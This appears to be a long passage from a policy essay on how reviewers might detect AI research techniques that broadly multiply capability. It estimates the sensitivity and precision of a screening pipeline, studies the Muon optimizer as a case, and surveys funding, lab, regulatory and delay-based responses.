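Another drawback of rewarding forecasts that resemble later papers is that the model learns where a field is already heading. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research proposals that match papers from the following year, and raised one model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. A proposal for diffusion models would have scored badly in 2015 because it would have matched few papers from the following year.

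### What average accuracy leaves out

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and papers on fashionable topics get more. A judge who correctly predicted that capsule networks would become famous would have been wrong to infer that they would be useful for many tasks. Comparing papers from the same subject and month reduces this problem, but one paper may still address a more fashionable question.

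Average accuracy also depends very little on rare successes. The 904 pairs from 2025 contain 1,808 papers. If one paper in 1,000 introduces a multiplier, about two of these do. A judge that got both wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points, and its score would still round to 83 percent. We therefore can't tell from that score, or from Wen and colleagues' 77 percent, whether the models notice multipliers or systematically overlook them.

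### Predicting spread directly

No published study seems to have tested whether people or language models can predict from a new AI paper how many kinds of task its technique will spread to. The closest work concerns scientific ideas in general.

*Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026) forecasts how later papers will use pairs of concepts in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and brain implants. In robotics, its forecasts explained 74 percent of the variation in how many later papers combined a pair with other concepts, but 8 percent of the variation in the balance between these uses and uses within the original pairing. The amount of later use was therefore much easier to predict than its breadth. The study didn't adjust the paper counts for each field's growth, which probably made them easier to forecast.

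*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses citation patterns to identify papers that supply reusable parts, such as methods, instruments and software, and finds that their influence spreads more broadly. Citation patterns take years to form, so the measure can't identify such a paper when it is published, but it could be used later to check forecasts.

Such a test would still be hard to run. Human experts and any capable language model already know what became of the transformer, so asking them to judge the 2017 paper would test their memory. Newer papers avoid this problem, but it may take five years to see how broadly their techniques apply, as it did for diffusion. Multipliers are also rare, so the result would be imprecise. If a forecaster identified 9 of 12 true multipliers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the forecaster's sensitivity would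 run from about 43 to 95 percent.

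## How a screen for early warning could work, and how often it would err

No one has shown that people or language models can pick out general capability multipliers by reading papers. A safety review could still use such readings if it followed them with experiments, applying a method that takes little effort to every paper and more demanding methods to the few that remain. Such a screen can err by missing multipliers, which lowers its sensitivity (the share of multipliers it flags), or by flagging ordinary papers, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged papers that describe multipliers). Because multipliers are rare, even a screen with good sensitivity may have low precision, flagging hundreds of ordinary papers for every multiplier it finds.

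### Reading, task tests and size tests

First, a language model reads the title and abstract of every new paper and ranks the papers by how widely their techniques are likely to spread. Comparing papers is easier than forecasting each one's influence, so the model could compare each paper with 20 others and rank it by its number of wins. Tong and colleagues score research ideas in a similar way, with a judge that compares every idea in a group with every other. A year's 20,000 papers would require 200,000 comparisons, since each comparison covers two papers. At 2,000 tokens per comparison and $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $400 a year.

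Next, engineers or coding agents reproduce each flagged technique and test it on at least two tasks unlike the original. Whether the gain carries over to these tasks is the best early evidence of breadth. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, made such a comparison on a single chip. They trained small language models and small image classifiers with the standard optimizer, AdamW, and a newer one, Muon. For each optimizer and task, they tried 23 combinations of settings in short runs, then used the best combination in five training runs from different random starting points. If a test like this takes 100 chip-hours at $2 an hour, it costs $200 per paper.

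Techniques that pass go on to size tests, which measure whether the compute-equivalent gain grows, holds steady or shrinks as networks get larger. The transformer would have passed these tests, since Gundlach and colleagues saw its advantage over the LSTM grow in networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their curves imply a gain of about 77 at 2017 training budgets. Their largest transformer run would have taken only a few hours on one of the chips Google used that year.

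Tests on larger networks cost more. Moonshot AI compared Muon with AdamW at five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At six floating-point operations per parameter per token, training all ten models takes about 1.4×10^21 operations. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second would need nearly 1,000 hours, which would cost about $2,000. Careful tuning could raise the cost tenfold, to $20,000 per technique.

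### How many multipliers the reading would catch

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers publish 20,000 AI papers a year and five of them introduce true multipliers. Suppose also that a judge ranks a random multiplier above a random ordinary paper 83 percent of the time, the accuracy that Tong and colleagues' model reached when it predicted citations.

To turn this figure into a sensitivity, we need to assume something about the judge's scores. Let the scores of ordinary papers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let those of multipliers follow the same curve shifted up by d. The difference between a random multiplier's score and a random ordinary paper's score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

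0.83 = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ reaches 0.83 at 0.954, so d is 0.954 × √2, or about 1.35.

If the reviewers flag the top 5 percent, or 1,000 papers, the cutoff is a score of 1.645, about 0.30 above the multipliers' average. Assuming the multipliers' scores are normally distributed, 38 percent of them fall above the cutoff. The reviewers would therefore catch about two of the five multipliers in an average year, and none in about one year in 11.

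To catch 80 percent of the multipliers, the reviewers have to lower the cutoff to 0.51, which is 0.84 below the multipliers' average of 1.35. About 31 percent of ordinary papers score above 0.51, so the reviewers would have to flag about 6,100 papers to find four multipliers.

### What the tests add

After the reading alone, only about one in 520 of the 1,000 flagged papers introduces a multiplier, compared with one in 4,000 among all papers. Suppose the task tests and the size tests each pass 80 percent of multipliers and 10 percent of other techniques. The 10 percent is close to the share of transformer changes that survived retesting, but the 80 percent is a guess.

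| Stage | Papers left, top 5% flagged | Multipliers left | Precision | Papers left, top 31% flagged | Multipliers left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 20,000 | 5 | 0.025% | 20,000 | 5 | 0.025% |
| After reading | 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.19% | 6,100 | 4.0 | 0.07% |
| After task tests | 101 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 615 | 3.2 | 0.5% |
| After size tests | 11 | 1.2 | 11% | 64 | 2.6 | 4% |

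Each round of tests raises precision about eightfold, because a multiplier is eight times as likely to pass as an ordinary technique. In the narrow version, specialists closely study 11 papers a year, one of which probably describes a multiplier. But the screen misses nearly four of the five multipliers, mostly at the reading stage, and later tests can't recover them. At the prices above, the narrow version costs about $2.2 million a year and the wide one about $13.5 million.

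Several of these assumptions are generous. Breadth may be harder to predict than citations. If a judge of breadth were right only 70 percent of the time, flagging the top 5 percent would catch 18 percent of multipliers, or fewer than one a year. Tong and colleagues' judge was right 85.7 percent of the time on computer science papers from 2025, but even at that accuracy the same screen would catch only 45 percent of multipliers.

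The tests may also reject more multipliers than the table assumes. Perhaps four of the seven techniques compared earlier would have passed the task tests in the year they appeared. Diffusion produced poor pictures in 2015, the first attempt to train a language model on human preferences disappointed its inventor, and training on checkable answers did little for most small models. If four in seven multipliers passed that stage, the narrow screen would end with 0.9 multipliers instead of 1.2.

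The two kinds of test are also likely to share some errors. A technique that passes the task tests because engineers tuned the baseline badly could pass the size tests for the same reason. If 30 percent of the ordinary techniques that passed the task tests also passed the size tests, final precision would fall from 11 to 4 percent.

Finally, no one knows the true base rate. If 20 of the 20,000 papers introduced multipliers, sensitivity would not change, but the narrow screen's final precision would rise to about 33 percent.

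### Muon, a test case for testing by size

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, according to the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in 2024, treats most of a layer's parameters as one table and adjusts the table as a whole. A typical adjustment is strong in a few directions and faint in many others, and Muon makes them about equally strong. It first divides the adjustment by its overall size, then changes the strength s of every direction five times according to

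s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If an adjustment has two directions with strengths 10 and 1, dividing both by √(10² + 1²) gives 0.995 and 0.0995. Five rounds of matrix multiplication then turn these into about 0.70 and 0.71, without the computer having to work out the directions. Jordan suspected that the weak directions matter for learning.

Muon came from contests to train a small network to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In October 2024 it improved the training-speed record for a small language model by 35 percent and cut the record for an image classifier from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. Weak baselines were less of a concern in these contests, because anyone who could tune AdamW to do as well could have taken the record back. Seven researchers set the next 12 language records, all using Muon. By the end of 2024 a reviewer could have concluded that Muon worked on two kinds of task in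 small networks, but its inventors listed its behaviour in very large networks as an open question.

#### The first size tests

Liu, Su and colleagues reported Moonshot's comparison of Muon with AdamW at five model sizes in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025). The original Muon lost its advantage as they trained larger networks for longer, because some parameters grew too large. They fixed this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The corrected version needed about 52 percent of AdamW's training computation, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency.

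A careful reviewer would have looked beyond that figure to the two curves that Liu and colleagues fitted:

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Here L is the loss and C is the computation. AdamW starts out worse but improves slightly faster, so Muon's gain at equal loss falls by about 8 percent with every tenfold increase in computation. Between the largest of these runs and a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2. Rounding in the published exponents is enough to put that last figure anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5. The reviewer could have concluded that Muon was worth using at moderate sizes, but not that it would halve the computation needed to train the largest models.

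In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a variant of Muon. This was strong evidence that Muon could work at that size, but without a matching model trained with AdamW, it didn't show how much Muon improved on AdamW.

#### Shrinking gains, then steady ones

Two months later, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reported that even the best optimizers' speedup fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon, one of the best, had fallen from 1.4 in the smallest models, and the fitted curves predicted that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. The study attributed larger published gains to weak baselines. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate doubled AdamW's speed. This explanation doesn't fit Moonshot's result well, because Liu and colleagues had searched for good AdamW settings and then reused them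 for Muon. Still, a reviewer who read the study in September 2025 could reasonably have taken Muon off the list.

In December 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues) gave a reason to reinstate Muon. The best learning rate and weight decay change with the size of the network, and the rule for the learning rate differs between optimizers. With the right rules, Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules it quickly vanished. Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls so slowly with computation. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in computation.

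The size tests therefore suggested a steady gain in one study and a gain about to disappear in the other. The studies covered a similar range of sizes, and both groups took care with their settings. A reviewer should require at least two independent size tests before dismissing a technique, and ask how each group chose its settings for the larger networks.

#### Muon's standing in 2026

Larger experiments have since contradicted the forecast for 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Nvidia, compared the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5×10^22 FLOP. In its fairest comparison, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and the same mini-batch size for both optimizers, Muon raised the average mathematics score from 79.7 to 82.5 and left the programming average unchanged. Muon also worked better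 with very large mini-batches, which let developers spread training over more chips.

At 72 billion parameters, Muon scored 4.5 points higher than AdamW in programming but 3.3 points lower in mathematics. The Muon run began with small mini-batches and enlarged them, while the AdamW run did not, so the optimizer may not explain all of the difference.

Developers have adopted Muon for language models before researchers have settled how much it saves. DeepSeek trained the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mostly with Muon, citing faster learning and better stability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement of Muon that adjusts each attention head separately, and reports that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found it useful. Muon is now an established optimizer for large language models, with a gain that is probably between 1.1 and 2. It isn't yet a general capability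 multiplier because it hasn't become standard for other kinds of task.

Small tests suggest that the result of a screen could depend on whether it compares optimizers on equal data or equal training time. In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 matched pairs of runs when both optimizers saw the same data. When both had the same training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language by 3 to 7 percent. The optimizer step took 56 to 70 percent of the training time with Muon and 6 to 9 percent with AdamW, so Muon processed less than half as much data in the same time. In Liu and colleagues' much larger runs, the step usually took only 1 to 3 percent of the time. A task test that compared the optimizers only at equal training time would have rejected Muon for language because of overhead that mostly disappears in large models.

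The same experiments suggest how much tuning a task test needs. With a single setting picked at random, Muon's loss during training averaged 13.7 percent worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW. With five settings to choose from, the gaps fell to 1.7 and 0.4 percent. Too little tuning can therefore make a good new technique look bad. A poor technique can also look good if the baseline it is compared with is badly tuned.

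### Reviewing once or reviewing again

A reviewer who reads each paper once, on the day it appears, has the most time to act but the least evidence. The reviewer could instead wait for a trigger, such as researchers in a second field getting good results with the technique. This happened within three and a half years in six of the seven cases compared earlier.

Suppose that 80 percent of multipliers and 2 percent of other techniques reach a second field within four years. Of one year's 20,000 papers, the trigger would flag four multipliers and 400 others. That is twice as many multipliers as the reviewer finds by reading abstracts and flagging 1,000 papers, and precision rises from 0.19 to 1 percent. The 80 and 2 percent figures are also guesses, but spread to a second field should be better evidence than an abstract, because it is part of what the reviewer is trying to predict.

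Waiting for a strong result in a second field can take too long. The transformer produced one in image recognition in October 2020, after OpenAI had published GPT-3. If the reviewers had counted language modelling as a separate field from translation, the first GPT would have been the trigger, in June 2018. Waiting for a second field would not have helped with Muon, which worked on both text and images from the start. A better trigger would have been the first large model that another group trained with it.

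A technique that triggers the screen should also be tested further before anyone reaches a verdict. Capsule networks, which did well on small datasets in several fields, would have triggered it too. Tests at larger scale on ordinary photographs would then have shown that they scaled poorly.

Diffusion, which attracted little interest for five years, most clearly shows the difference between a single review and repeated review. A single review in March 2015 would probably have ended at the reading or the task tests. With repeated review, the use of diffusion in audio would have triggered another review by February 2021, 18 months before the release of Stable Diffusion. This second-field trigger would have come eight months later than the picture-quality trigger described earlier, but it doesn't depend on choosing the right measure in advance.

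### An early-warning system in biotechnology

James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT built and tested DELPHI ("Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact"), a system that follows papers after publication, and described it in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2021. It draws on papers from 42 biotechnology-related journals between 1980 and 2019, arranged as a network of 7.8 million items, such as papers and authors, with 201 million links between them. DELPHI uses the way a paper's links grow in its first years to predict whether the paper will end up among the most central 5 percent for its age.

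In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies. Weis and Jacobson published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would reach the top 5 percent, so others could check the forecasts later.

DELPHI's sensitivity of 95 percent is far higher than the 38 percent calculated for reading abstracts. However, it is based on only 20 cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 75 to nearly 100 percent. DELPHI's task was also easier, because it could use other scientists' responses to a paper, and its target is much broader than a multiplier. If a similar system flagged the top 5 percent of 20,000 AI papers and caught all five multipliers, only one flagged paper in 200 would introduce one, so the task and size tests would still be necessary.

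DELPHI measures success by a paper's importance within biotechnology, so a version for AI would need a different measure, such as the number of separate fields whose papers use the technique. Reviewers could combine this version with rereading all papers from the past five years every year. At the prices assumed above, ranking those 100,000 papers again would cost about $2,000.

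## Who could review such work, and what they could do about it

The narrow version of the screen leaves specialists with about 11 papers a year, one of which probably introduces a multiplier. Someone has to run the screen and decide what to do with those papers. Funders learn about research before it begins, laboratories see it before publication, and governments can impose rules on both. Conferences usually see it last, because most AI researchers post their papers online before peer review. The transformer paper was public in June 2017, and the conference that accepted it met in December.

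### Forms for authors

NeurIPS tried a simple kind of review in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement on the work's ethical aspects and its consequences for society. The organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that they covered privacy, the environment, jobs and inequality, but varied widely in how specific they were. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. An open question can produce a statement like the 2020 diffusion paper's, which predicted familiar harms but not how widely the method would spread.

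NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist's guidance asks authors to mention any direct path to harm, such as the use of a better image generator to make fake photographs. It adds that they needn't point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train such generators faster. This spares authors a lot of speculation, but it exempts general capability multipliers almost by definition, so a paper introducing Muon or batch normalization could have left the question blank.

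Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a form, the "X-risk sheet", on which researchers describe how their work might hasten general capabilities and state whether it improves abilities such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning and following clear instructions. The sheet is meant for safety researchers too, so it could have drawn attention to learning from human preferences, even though that work came from a safety team.

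Most AI papers improve something on the list, so a yes does little to single out multipliers. Suppose the answer would be yes for 95 percent of papers that introduce multipliers and 60 percent of other papers. About one in 2,500 papers with a yes would then introduce a multiplier, compared with one in 4,000 of all papers. The written explanations might still help whoever does the first reading. The sheet is still voluntary, and mostly researchers close to its authors seem to have used it.

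### Conditions on funding

A funder has more power than a conference, because researchers need the money before they can start. Stanford University used this power in its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to a large AI grant programme had to describe their project's risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then discussed the plan with them, and the university released the money only after they had completed the process.

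*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the review's first year. Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent thought the review had influenced their project's design (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 77 percent), and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, dual use (the potential to use the work for harm as well as good) and unrepresentative data. These results suggest that researchers will tolerate such a review, but they don't show whether the panel's predictions were right.

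The review also fills a gap in US research ethics. Under federal rules, the boards that protect human subjects should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

A funder, though, would often review multipliers too early to recognize them. In 2014, a panel reviewing a grant application for the attention mechanism would have seen a promise of better translations of long sentences, but no results. A funder would also miss most of the relevant work, because companies paid for five of the seven techniques compared earlier. Only the original attention mechanism and diffusion came from universities.

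### Rules for dangerous biology

Governments have the most experience with this problem in biology. A 2012 US policy listed 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. A federally funded project needed special review if it involved at least one item from each list.

The policy followed a dispute over two studies in which researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the researchers and journals to leave out the methods. But officials had no workable way to share the missing details with only the scientists and health agencies that needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and by June both had appeared in full and were among the best-known influenza studies in the world.

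A 2017 framework added a higher level of review for projects likely to create especially dangerous pathogens, but only a handful of projects received it in the first several years. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed that deadline and still had not issued the promised replacement at the start of 2026.

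After more than a decade, officials were still arguing over which experiments to cover. AI reviewers would have a harder time, because biologists can at least name the pathogens that worry them. No list of dangerous AI subjects drawn up in 2014 would have included French translation. A list of effects would work better. It might cover any technique whose compute-equivalent gain is above 2 on two kinds of task or grows with scale, but someone would have to run the tests first.

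### What laboratories already do

Laboratories already review techniques before publication, mainly to protect their business. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

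This is the closest thing to a working screen for multipliers. Its reviewers understand the techniques, can see unpublished experiments and can act before the idea is public. But they can also hold back results that embarrass the company. According to the same report, the company stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model compared badly with OpenAI's GPT-4.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic tested whether outsiders could do such work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

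METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its staff guessed that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

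Anthropic kept the right to remove anything confidential and used it heavily. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where material is missing. The missing material matters for forecasting multipliers because it includes the analysis of what might slow the research down, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

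The arrangement shows that a small outside team can examine a company's secrets without publishing them. The review took roughly half a person-year, so two such reviews a year at each of five leading companies would occupy about five people. However, METR was measuring the overall pace of research, and a reviewer looking for particular techniques would need to see material that Anthropic shows only to employees who need it.

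### A shared measure of progress

OpenAI made a different decision about similar information the same month. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text before any further training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers common safety measures more urgent.

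The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text the model has not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

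In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 12 released models among the 13 that OpenAI reported. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Such figures would let a reviewer see the combined effect of a company's secret techniques without learning what they are. A sudden drop could also come from more computation or better training text, so the company would have to report those too. With all three, a reviewer could estimate a compute-equivalent gain and ask about anything unusual.

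Log-perplexity can miss major gains in capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although nearly three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so a reviewer who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed one of the decade's most important multipliers. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and OpenAI tests on its own private code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

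Knowing a model's loss is also not enough to know what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in response to the figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki also writes that, after the recent avalanche of fundamental advances in mathematics, deep learning "could conceivably see a similar avalanche" as soon as 2027. It would be better to start building a review system before any such avalanche. If AI systems produced 50 multipliers in a year instead of five, a screen with the same sensitivity would send ten times as many to specialists. Many of the 50 might also never appear in a paper.

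### What proposed laws would cover

Dario Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He opposes stopping development altogether.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, explains that these would require companies to assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. The government could block a training run as well as a release. To slow frontier development, Amodei prefers limits based on a model's abilities over caps on computation.

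All of these powers apply to models. Only the embedded evaluators would be likely to see a technique before a company trained a large model with it, because they would have access similar to an employee's. Even that access might not be enough at a company that hides its multipliers from most employees, so the law would have to guarantee access to research that the company restricts internally.

Amodei's limits on abilities could still restrain a developer who had found any kind of multiplier. But none of his principles, as Parekh describes them, would let an official review a new technique in a published paper. Congress may write different rules. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for January, when their party takes control of both houses, though any bill will need the President's signature.

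One advantage of regulating models is that the regulator doesn't have to recognise the next attention mechanism, because its effects will show up in a model's test results. The disadvantage is that by the time tests on a large model show what a technique can do, other developers may already be training with it.

### Responses to a flag

How reviewers should respond to a flagged paper depends on how often the screen is wrong. At the narrow screen's final precision of 11 percent, they would respond to about nine papers for each real multiplier. The benefit of responding to a real multiplier must therefore be at least nine times the burden of responding to one paper. At 4 percent precision, it must be at least 25 times that burden.

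Updating forecasts easily meets this standard. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Amodei wants to strengthen, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a new technique had a compute gain of 4, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with 2.5×10^25 FLOP and fall outside the law. A flag on the technique would give officials warning that the threshold was about to become outdated. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, so officials would have a regular occasion to act.

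A somewhat more expensive response is to apply the technique to an existing model and test the result for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it released the parameters of its gpt-oss models. It trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. A large developer or a government institute could afford to do this for 11 techniques a year. Finding no dangerous abilities would be weak reassurance about a technique whose gain grows with scale.

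Reviewers could also warn other developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But describing a multiplier to competitors would let them use it. Reviewers might still give a useful warning by saying only that some abilities will probably arrive sooner than expected, and sharing the tests that revealed them.

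Restricting details goes further, and it isn't obvious whom this would protect. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the manufacturer can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. Publication helps attackers more if they can apply the knowledge and would not have found it otherwise, and it helps defenders more if a remedy exists and is easy to distribute.

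The usual argument for disclosure, that it helps people fix a flaw, is weak for a general multiplier because there is no flaw to fix. But most criminals couldn't use a better way to train large networks, because they don't have the chips. Rival laboratories are best able to exploit it, so restricting the details would mainly slow competition between large developers. A finished model that anyone can download poses a more direct risk of misuse.

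The strongest response is to delay use. Anthropic has begun a mild version of this for models by promising not to use a new frontier model to improve future ones "for the first 14 days after training", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

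In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A ban on using one new technique would also have little effect unless the technique were far better than the alternatives. Even then, an inspector would have to find out whether a company was using it, which could mean looking for a single line in a very large program.

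### Objections to holding research back

The history of the seven techniques only partly supports the objection that others will soon find the same idea. Two groups published close relatives of attention within two months, and highway networks preceded residual connections. A six-month embargo would have expired long after the rival papers appeared. But no one published a close equivalent of batch normalization at the time, and four years passed before Song and Ermon reached nearly the same method as diffusion. The companies' behaviour also counts against the objection, because DeepMind would have little reason to hold papers for six months, or Anthropic to redact its evidence, if a short lead were worthless. A few months may be enough to test a technique, but not to prepare society for it.

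Critics also worry that secrecy concentrates power and gives companies a respectable excuse for protecting their profits. The suppressed Gemini comparison suggests this worry is justified. One remedy is to let outsiders decide what to restrict, with an expiry date for each restriction and a public count of those in force. Current practice is far from this. For METR's assessment, Anthropic itself chose what to redact. Publication wouldn't spread power evenly either, since gains that grow with scale favour the developers with the most chips.

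Flagging a paper can also draw attention to the idea that reviewers want to contain, as happened in the bird flu dispute. Anyone who obtained the screen's final list would have about a one in nine chance of picking a multiplier from it, compared with one in 4,000 for a paper chosen at random. Reviewers would have to keep the list private, at least until they had finished testing. Secrecy would make it harder for a researcher to challenge a mistaken flag, so the process would need a confidential appeal.

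Delaying publication can also postpone useful work. Holding back diffusion models in 2020 might have postponed fake photographs, but also AlphaFold 3. If reviewers held 11 flagged papers for six months, they would usually delay ten ordinary ones for no benefit. They can avoid most of these delays by letting publication go ahead while they update forecasts and run tests, and by asking for a delay only when those tests find a specific danger that someone can use the extra time to reduce.
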